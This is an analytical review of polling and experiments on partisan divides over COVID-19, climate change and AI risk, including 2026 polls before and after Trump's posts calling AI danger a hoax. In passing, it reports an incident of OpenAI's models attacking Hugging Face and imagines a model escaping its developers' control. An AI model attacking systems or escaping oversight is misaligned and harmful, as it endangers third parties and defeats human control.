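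The partisan gap in opinion on COVID-19 opened within months, while the gap on climate took about a decade. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between March 20 and 23, 2020, and surveyed them again several times over the following year. In the first survey, when Congress was about to pass a relief bill almost unanimously, party affiliation already predicted people's worries, behaviour and policy preferences more consistently than anything else the researchers measured.

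Democrats were more concerned about COVID-19 than Republicans and more likely to report following official health advice. Each party preferred policies that fit its existing politics. Republicans were more likely to support restrictions on cross-border trade and travel, while Democrats were more likely to want the government to pay for testing and treatment.

In mid-March 2020, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew that the COVID-19 outbreak was a major threat to the health of the population. By July, those shares had risen to 85% and 46%, widening the gap from 26 points to 39. Trust in medical scientists at first rose only among Democrats. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in them went from 37% in early 2019 to 53% in the spring of 2020, while the Republican share stayed just above 30%.

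Surveys can exaggerate partisan gaps, because some people answer questions about a virus to show support for their party. People's behavior suggests that much of the partisan gap on COVID-19 was real. Using location data from about 15 million smartphones a day, Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues found 14% less physical distancing between March and May 2020 in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 than in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A difference remained after they adjusted for population density, income and local case numbers.

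Survey respondents may answer to make a political point, so Jacob Wallace and colleagues' 2023 study of excess deaths, which doesn't rely on what people say, is stronger evidence still. They matched 538,159 people who died in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter registrations from 2017. Before vaccines became available to all adults in May 2021, excess death rates did not clearly differ by party. From then until the end of the year, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher. This is the 43% difference cited earlier, and the two figures together imply that deaths ran about 26% above normal among Republicans and 18% among Democrats.

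The timing suggests that vaccination explains the difference, which was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what each person had died of. Most of the difference came from Ohio, and two states may not represent the country. The method compares each group with its own past, which mostly accounts for any long-standing differences in health or occupation between Republicans and Democrats, but not for differences that mattered only during the pandemic, such as working in a crowded meat plant.

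### AI before September 2026

For AI, the partisan gap over whether the risk is real was small or absent for several years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Ideology and party overlap but are not identical. In a 2025 poll for the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the economy more than it helped, according to the institute's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of reasoning, tested 16 worries about AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern.

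The parties were already further apart on regulation. In the surveys of about 500 local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* shows that officials of the two parties expected mostly similar effects from AI but differed more about what to do. Republicans were less supportive of almost every policy, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair.

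Public opinion looked much the same in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a panel of about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party for identical questions. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years. That difference could be chance, because the margin of error for a gap between parties in a survey of this size is about 7 points. But 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 22-point gap that is too large to be chance.

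Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked about particular effects, and here the partisan gap varied a great deal:

| AI will have a negative effect on … (June–July 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
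| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| The United States as a whole | 41% | 36% | 5 points |

The parties differed most where AI touches a subject that already divided them. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so a Democrat who worries about carbon emissions has a reason to dislike them that is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Climate change could therefore make AI more partisan even if nobody draws an analogy between the two.

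Two other results from the Annenberg surveys suggest that opinions about AI had not yet become fixed. Similar shares of Democrats (20%) and Republicans (19%) had not used AI in the past month, whereas behaviour in the pandemic divided people by party. Between the two waves, about four months apart, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, even though Trump supports new centres. The Republican shift probably occurred because the centres had become a local issue about noise, water and electricity bills.

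The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) described AI as "not a polarized issue", though it noted partisan differences.

### Polls before and after Trump's posts

Trump's posts of September 14, 2026, which dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax, provide a rough natural experiment. Republicans should have become less worried about AI soon afterwards if they take their views on it from Trump, and Democrats should have become more worried if they react against him.

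The earliest poll with party figures began the next day. *Trump and AI* (2026), a page of results that names no sponsor, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. In it, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they prioritised safety over innovation in AI. Asked which Trump put first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were unsure. A party cue can't have much effect until supporters have received it, and two days may have been too short for many Republicans to learn Trump's position.

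A wider gap appeared in polls taken over the next three weeks. YouGov surveyed Americans for *The Economist* from September 18 to 21. Its report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), says that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. From September 24 to 28, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that finished on October 5, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

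YouGov (2026) had asked a similar question in May and found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 17–Mar. 20 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| May 9–11 | YouGov, for *The Economist* | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
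| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| **Sept. 14** | | **Trump's posts** | | | |
| Sept. 15–16 | *Trump and AI*, no sponsor named | Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Sept. 18–21 | YouGov, for *The Economist* | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Sept. 24–28 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
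| Sept. 30–Oct. 5 | Reuters/Ipsos | Support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 points |

The two questions about speed give the most suggestive comparison. Democrats answered almost identically in May and late September, while the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September, which is consistent with Republicans having followed Trump. But the two pollsters recruit differently. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys, whereas NORC recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses. The share of people who thought AI was moving too slowly was 2% in the first poll and 8% in the second, which could reflect a real change or a difference between the samples.

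There is no sign that the partisan gap on regulation grew. It was 24 points in the spring, 22 in the summer and 19 after the posts. The last figure comes from a different pollster, which asked a different question, but a sharp Republican turn against regulation should still have been visible.

In *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found that 64% of likely voters surveyed on September 16, 17 and 20 thought the government needed to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March. The rise is within the margin of error. But if Republicans are about two-fifths of voters, a 15-point fall in their support would have lowered the total by 6 points unless other voters had moved the other way.

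### Navigator's September and October waves

The largest shift in answers to an identical question comes from Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that AI's net favourability among Republicans (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in the survey of October 1 to 5.

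It is unclear from Navigator's October report whether the September interviews took place before or after Trump's posts, so the survey does not establish that frightening news turned Republicans against AI and that Trump won them back. If the interviews came after the posts, the posts did not prevent the low point, and something later must explain the recovery.

Other Americans also came to view AI more favourably. Net favourability for the whole sample rose from −9 to +1. If each wave had 1,000 respondents, 400 of them Republicans, the Republicans' 16-point rise would account for 6.4 of the 10 points, and everyone else must have risen by about 6 points. Republicans would therefore have moved about 10 points more than everyone else, but with samples of that size chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 17 points. There is no sign that people outside the party turned against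 AI in reaction to Trump.

People can also view AI favourably without thinking it is safe. For example, they may enjoy using a chatbot but fear what a later model could do.

### What the timing cannot establish

Even a perfectly timed pair of polls would not prove that Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, because too much else happened in those weeks. Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown at almost the same time. Later in September or in early October, Trump met with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, according to Navigator Research. He also announced that several large developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles. A Republican might have been less worried in October because Trump had called the danger a hoax or because he seemed to have dealt with it.

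The midterm campaign was under way as well, and people become more partisan about most subjects before an election.

There is no control group for comparison, because anyone could have heard about the posts. However, in Navigator Research's October survey, 59% had heard little or nothing about Trump's meeting with the executives and the order he signed to rename AI "Super Intelligence". If many people missed the posts too, the average change among Republicans understates the effect on those who read them.

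The people in each group may also change. If a Republican who is alarmed by AI started calling herself an independent, the remaining Republicans would look less worried although nobody's view of AI had changed. This is unlikely to matter much over three weeks but could over several years. Gadarian and her co-authors avoided the problem during the pandemic by surveying the same people repeatedly. Annenberg could do the same for AI, because 1,241 people answered both its spring and its summer surveys. Interviewing them a third time would show whether those who were Republicans in July had become less worried, but not why.

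Longer trends suggest that the gap may not have begun with Trump. Between 2023 and 2026, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The new gap came almost entirely from liberals becoming more concerned, whereas the gap on climate change grew between 2001 and 2010 mostly because Republicans became more doubtful. The AI pattern looks more like the early change in trust in medical scientists.

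### Risk and regulation

Americans of both parties take the danger seriously when pollsters ask directly, although the totals vary with the wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a mid-September *Politico* poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

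People can agree that an event is possible, or be concerned about it, while thinking it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so these results don't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe. The parties differed much more on the question that used the stronger phrase "very serious" than on the earlier, milder questions. Part of the apparent growth in the gap over risk may come from that difference in wording.

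Republican support for AI regulation does not seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. In the autumn polls, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, about twice the share who called the risks very serious. Many must have had other reasons, and concern about jobs is a likely one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for big companies and 60% for illegal immigrants, 商傳媒 reports. Persuading Republicans that AI will not cause human extinction might therefore do little to reduce their support for regulation.

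In an AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults gave high importance to each of two government aims, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. Very few people object to these aims when a question mentions no drawbacks, just as few object to planting trees. They may divide over a bill that would raise prices, delay products or give a federal agency more power.

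Voters have also not clearly taken a side on federal preemption of state AI laws. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 47% of Republicans said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 37% were not sure. Among Democrats, 57% preferred the federal government and 15% the states. The question did not cover whether the federal government should stop states from enforcing their own laws, so the results give little support to either side.

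The climate record gives reason to doubt that legislators will follow such majorities. Half of Republican voters can support a policy for years while none of their representatives votes for it, particularly if few voters care enough about it to change their vote. Even Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* said that AI was not the most important issue for most Americans and should not be, 商傳媒 reports.

### Whom people trust with AI

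Public trust in the parties still looks very different on AI than on climate change. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better, and roughly three in ten said neither would.

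Navigator Research found a larger Democratic lead, 32% to 23%, but it asked about "Trump and Republicans" instead of the party alone. Neither party has yet made AI its own issue, as 44% of respondents trusted neither side on it or did not know, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

Questions that name Trump produce the widest partisan gaps. In *Trump and AI*, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy. This 36-point gap mostly reflects opinions of Trump himself, since his overall approval was 4% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans. Republicans' approval of him was 37 points lower on AI than overall, but only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure.

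That uncertainty means Trump could persuade them, but so could others. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of Republicans already said that his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Most of the executives who have warned about AI are not well known. In Navigator Research's survey, 83% of Americans did not know Amodei and 65% did not know Sam Altman, so voters have less reason to reject their warnings out of personal dislike than they had with Al Gore. Elon Musk, who echoed the call for a slowdown, is the exception. He is well known, and Republicans view him favourably by a margin of 31 points.

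Many Americans distrust the government as a whole as well as both parties. About two-thirds told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI was used appropriately. Democrats and independents leaned that way, while Republicans were divided. Many people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. Roger Bate could cite this doubt to support his suspicion of official power, although people who think the government is doing too little have a different complaint from his.

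### China and the willingness to slow down

Republicans and Democrats may disagree most about AI when asked to weigh safety against the race with China. Respondents in the *Politico* poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the risk of destruction. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to consider competition with countries such as China highly important, though slightly fewer than half of all adults did.

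Republicans can therefore believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose an American slowdown, because they expect China to carry on. Supporters of the Byrd–Hagel resolution could likewise oppose the Kyoto Protocol without denying climate science. Evidence that China would accept similar limits, or that a safety test delays a release by only a few weeks, would address these Republicans' concern about China more directly than further evidence that AI is dangerous.

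The poll shows that fears of China and the division over regulation go together, but not that the fears drive the division, as Goddard's headline claims. Republicans may oppose a slowdown because they fear China, or they may cite China because Trump does. People's views on AI and China also seem unsettled. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring how AI would affect American competition with China, 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected a negative effect, about 5% of each expected a positive one, and roughly three in ten had no answer. The question is ambiguous, since a "negative" effect could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. But if the public had firmly accepted Trump's case for racing ahead, more people would probably have expected a positive effect.

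## Experiments on party cues, messengers and comparisons

Unlike the polls on Trump's posts, randomised experiments have a control group. Researchers have run many on climate policy and several on COVID-19. Few experiments on AI vary the party behind a proposal, and no published experiment appears to test whether comparing AI with climate change or COVID-19 changes what people want governments to do about AI.

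### Who proposes a carbon price

In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) describe an experiment on a national panel of 1,056 Americans in 2014. Each person read about one of two ways to put a price on carbon: a cap on emissions with tradable allowances, which Democrats had championed, or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes, an idea popular with some conservatives. Some respondents read that Democrats in the House of Representatives had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse. All respondents rated their support from −3 to +3 and said whether they would e-mail their representative in favour of the policy.

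| Who proposed the policy | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Democrats willing to e-mail | Republicans willing to e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic politicians | 1.45 | −0.07 | 43% | 22% |
| Republican politicians | 0.85 | 0.67 | 30% | 30% |

The parties' support differed by 1.52 points when Democrats made the proposal and by 0.18 when Republicans made it. The 21-point gap in willingness to e-mail also disappeared. But the average of the two parties' support hardly changed (0.69 with Democratic sponsors, 0.76 with Republican ones), because Republican sponsorship reduced support in one party about as much as it increased support in the other. The gap between the parties still matters because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some from each party.

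The choice between the two policies mattered less. Respondents rated the carbon tax 0.33 points higher, and Republicans did not prefer the "conservative" option any more strongly than Democrats did. This is only weak evidence that people ignore a policy's content, because both policies raise the price of carbon and a casual reader might not see much difference between them.

Each respondent learned both who supported the policy and who opposed it, so the experiment can't separate following one's own party from reacting against the other. Other experiments have found both effects. Stephen Nicholson reported in 2012 that naming the other party's leaders turned people against a bill, while naming their own leaders did little to win them over. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) used issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, and told people about one or the other.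 Republicans tended to move in whichever direction they heard he favoured. If the same is true of AI, Trump could turn Republicans either for or against an AI law.

Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people were told the leader's position.

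Van Boven and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how other people would rate the policies. Respondents guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic proposal −0.82, when the actual average was −0.07, and that the average Democrat would rate a Republican proposal −0.05, when the actual average was 0.85. Respondents who expected their own party to follow the cue more closely also tended to follow it more closely themselves. Van Boven and colleagues therefore suggest correcting these guesses. This might work, but the study did not randomly vary what respondents believed about others, and respondents may have assumed that their party agreed with them.

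### Messages about scientific consensus

Another way to keep party out of a message is to tell people what scientists think. Sander van der Linden and three colleagues tested this in a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimate of that agreement by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called perceived consensus a "gateway belief". In their model, learning that scientists agree makes people more likely to believe in human-caused warming and to worry about it, which makes them more likely to support action.

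Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Defenders of the model reply that the effect on support is indirect. An indirect effect could be too small to detect in a sample of that size, but an effect that small would not change much politically.

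Later studies had larger samples. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments, mostly on climate change and genetically modified food. A single message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and their acceptance of the scientific facts by 0.12. Effects of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 71st on the first measure but only to the 55th on the second. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested consensus messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries and found slight increases in belief and worry but no direct effect on support for public action, which is consistent with Kahan's doubts about policy.

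People warning about AI can't honestly copy the 97% message. The nearest equivalent would be the survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A reader could conclude from it that the danger is serious, or that nearly half the experts put the chance below 10%.

### Politicians and experts during COVID-19

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each respondent read one of two plans. One put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, and the other put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly credited the plan to liberal politicians, conservative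 politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3.

| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own side | 1.00 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| The other side | 0.66 |

The experts were no more persuasive than a respondent's own politicians, but they did not put off the other side. A coalition of both sides had nearly the same advantage, so having opponents among the sponsors did little harm as long as the respondent's own side was there too.

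The content of the COVID-19 plan mattered more than twice as much as which side proposed it. The public health plan scored 0.77 points higher than the economic plan (1.26 versus 0.49), while a plan scored 0.34 points higher when it came from a person's own side rather than the other. For carbon pricing, the proposer mattered more than the content, probably because the two carbon policies differed much less than the two COVID-19 plans did. Party cues also divided people less over the more popular COVID-19 plan.

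The effect of the cues was largest in Sweden and Italy and close to zero in Britain. In the United States it was not significantly above average, so Americans were not unusually easy to divide. People in many countries seem ready to take sides when their leaders do. This fits what happened early in the pandemic in countries such as Denmark and Canada, where the public stayed united while party leaders agreed.

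Flores and colleagues found a similar pattern that autumn when they asked 2,463 of the same Americans about sharing vaccines with other countries. In a University of Colorado Boulder article about the research, Flores recommended that governments "keep prominent politicians out of the spotlight of crisis communication".

That advice depends on people continuing to see the experts as neutral. The main experiment took place five months into the pandemic, and many Republicans have since lost trust in health officials. The researchers also asked participants how much they liked and trusted each group before showing them a plan, which may have reminded participants which side they were on. However, the researchers point out that American studies without such questions have found effects of similar size.

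*Partisan polarization and resistance to elite messages* reports two online surveys of about 2,000 Pennsylvanians each in the spring of 2020. In the second, naming public health experts as supporters of a policy caused no backlash, but naming government officials lowered support in both parties. An official can therefore be a worse messenger than a scientist even when no party is named.

### Who delivers a message about AI

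The best-documented experiment on messengers and AI is about AI's environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text described either AI's environmental benefits or its energy use and emissions, and attributed the information to either a scientist or a news outlet.

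On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29. The negative texts also increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, but only by 5 points. As in the research on consensus messages, people's beliefs about a problem seem much easier to change than their support for policies to address it.

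Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither messenger belonged to a party, so a Republican reader had no political reason to trust one over the other. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to the same text from Al Gore or Josh Hawley.

People who read about the environmental effects of AI's energy use also became about 11 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Some people seem to judge AI as a whole, so an argument about data centres could change how they feel about other dangers, even unrelated ones.

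In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers had first described it as politically biased. The experiment tested AI as a messenger and did not cover warnings about AI's dangers, but a politician who calls AI scientists partisan may weaken their warnings in the same way.

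*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. It concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, which should discourage campaigners who hope that a party fight will at least get voters' attention. But the study was about technological change and the economy, and people might respond differently to a party fight over a model that had escaped its developers' control.

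In the summer of 2026, the market research firm Engagious tested a script about AI catastrophe in focus groups where people rated it continuously as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, even though Republicans generally like Musk. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face, and conservatives then took the danger much more seriously.

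This was not a randomised experiment. The August groups met after more news about the attack had come out, and the firm had changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result is still a good reason to run a randomised test of citing an incident against citing a famous name. Conservatives in the groups also preferred specific measures, such as incident reporting, to "more regulation", and people supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

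### Nobody has tested the comparison itself

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of opinion on AI rules in seven countries, compares rules written by governments with rules written by companies, not one party's rules with another's. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied the content and source of messages to Americans, but the messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models.

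Experiments on subjects other than AI give mixed evidence that a comparison can change policy preferences. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime in an invented city. About three-quarters of those who read that crime was a beast suggested tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read that it was a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and found no such effect. An explicit comparison between AI and climate change might have more influence than a single word, because Americans already have strong feelings about climate policy.

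Those feelings also make the comparison hard to test. If Republicans become less worried about AI after reading that it resembles climate change, they may have accepted an argument about failed predictions, or they may simply have taken the words "climate change" as a cue to which side they were on. A comparison with the ozone layer can help separate these explanations, because scientists also warned about an invisible, worldwide danger in that case, but the issue never became partisan.

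A good experiment would give all participants the same account of the Hugging Face attack and the same bill, such as one requiring yearly audits of the largest developers. One group would read nothing more. The other groups would each read that scientists had issued a similar warning about climate change, COVID-19 or the ozone layer, in passages of equal length that left out what happened next. If the climate passage made Republicans less supportive of the bill and the ozone passage did not, the likely cause would be climate change's partisan associations. A second experiment could add the ending each camp prefers, either that the warnings were exaggerated or that they were ignored. It could also vary whether the comparison is attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or no one.

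Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance of a serious AI disaster and rate both the audits and a complete halt to frontier development. The comparison might change support for the halt, which resembles a lockdown, without changing support for the audits. Participants could also send a real message to Congress, and the researchers would interview them again a month later.

The sample would have to be large because the experiment is mainly meant to test whether the comparison affects the two parties differently. If about half the respondents would give a particular answer anyway, researchers need roughly 800 people from each party in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effects on Republicans and Democrats. Four groups would take about 6,300 people, and detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many. Studies with 2,000 respondents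 could easily miss such differences.

### Keeping AI from dividing by party

The experiments give supporters of regulation a reason to seek sponsors from both parties before they publicise a bill. In the COVID-19 study, people supported proposals from a bipartisan coalition nearly as much as proposals from their own side. By this standard, the bipartisan July version of the FRONTIER Act was better placed to win public support than the December revision. For the same reason, Celeste Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act could matter to Republican voters if they hear about it.

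Leaving politicians out altogether is harder because only they can pass laws, but scientists and engineers could still explain the danger in their place. They would have to avoid endorsing candidates or attaching other causes to their warnings, because they reassure both sides only while both consider them neutral. Judging by the focus groups, company executives are poor substitutes.

People who doubt a risk may also be persuaded by messengers from their own side. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on a month-long online advertising campaign aimed at Republicans in two congressional districts. Its videos featured a retired Air Force general and Bob Inglis, a Republican who had lost his seat in Congress after accepting climate science. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The study didn't test the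 same message from liberals, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the speakers.

Opponents of regulation who want people to judge AI bills on cost or effectiveness should also avoid appeals to party. A critic who calls AI warnings a Democratic hoax may win over Republicans but gives Democrats a reason to support bills they have not read, including bad ones. Critics could instead argue against a particular bill alongside a Democrat who opposes it, as Nancy Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047.

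Someone whose only aim is to stop a bill may gain from a division between the parties, because a united minority in the Senate can block most legislation. Supporters of a bill can also be tempted to encourage division, since party conflict raises money and brings out volunteers, though the finding of Battiston and colleagues suggests that it may mobilise people less than they hope.

People might also find it easier to agree about AI harms other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern about AI. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organisations, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Emphasising jobs also has political drawbacks, because the left and right already disagree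 about jobs, and a law written to protect them might do nothing to keep a dangerous model under control.

### One message, one survey

Most of these experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading one short text. A real party cue reaches people repeatedly, from relatives and television as well as politicians, so a single exposure may understate its effect. But experiments can also exaggerate the effect, because they make people pay attention to a message they might have scrolled past and usually shield them from the other side's reply.

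Effects on opinion also fade. In experiments published in 2018, Alexander Coppock and two co-authors had Americans read newspaper opinion pieces, and about half of the immediate change in opinion remained a month later. That is a good result for one article, but a legislator deciding how to vote next year needs to know what voters will think then, and few researchers have followed people for that long.

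A before-and-after survey without a control group is even harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. However, people chose from a few broad ranges, the average rose by only 6 points, and 61% did not change their answer. The audience had also chosen to hear the argument, and they gave their second answers in the same room right after hearing Soares speak.

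Survey answers can also differ from behaviour, since saying one would e-mail Congress takes less effort than doing it. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff avoided this problem in a 2023 study by e-mailing more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy and recording who engaged with the material. Stories attracted about as much engagement as expert information. However, opening a link takes much less commitment than voting for a bill.

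Experience of AI may affect people's opinions less than campaigners expect. Margalit and Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers, randomly assigned them a human or an AI boss, and surveyed them three times. Having an AI boss affected how well people worked but not their views on using AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change those views. Everyday experience of AI therefore may not bring the two parties' opinions closer together.

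Trump's posts have made future experiments on party cues harder to interpret. If Republicans in the control group already know that he calls the danger a hoax, telling the treatment group will change little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that his opinion never mattered. They can avoid this by testing a policy he has taken no position on, such as independent audits of a developer's safety work, and by asking people beforehand what they think his position is.
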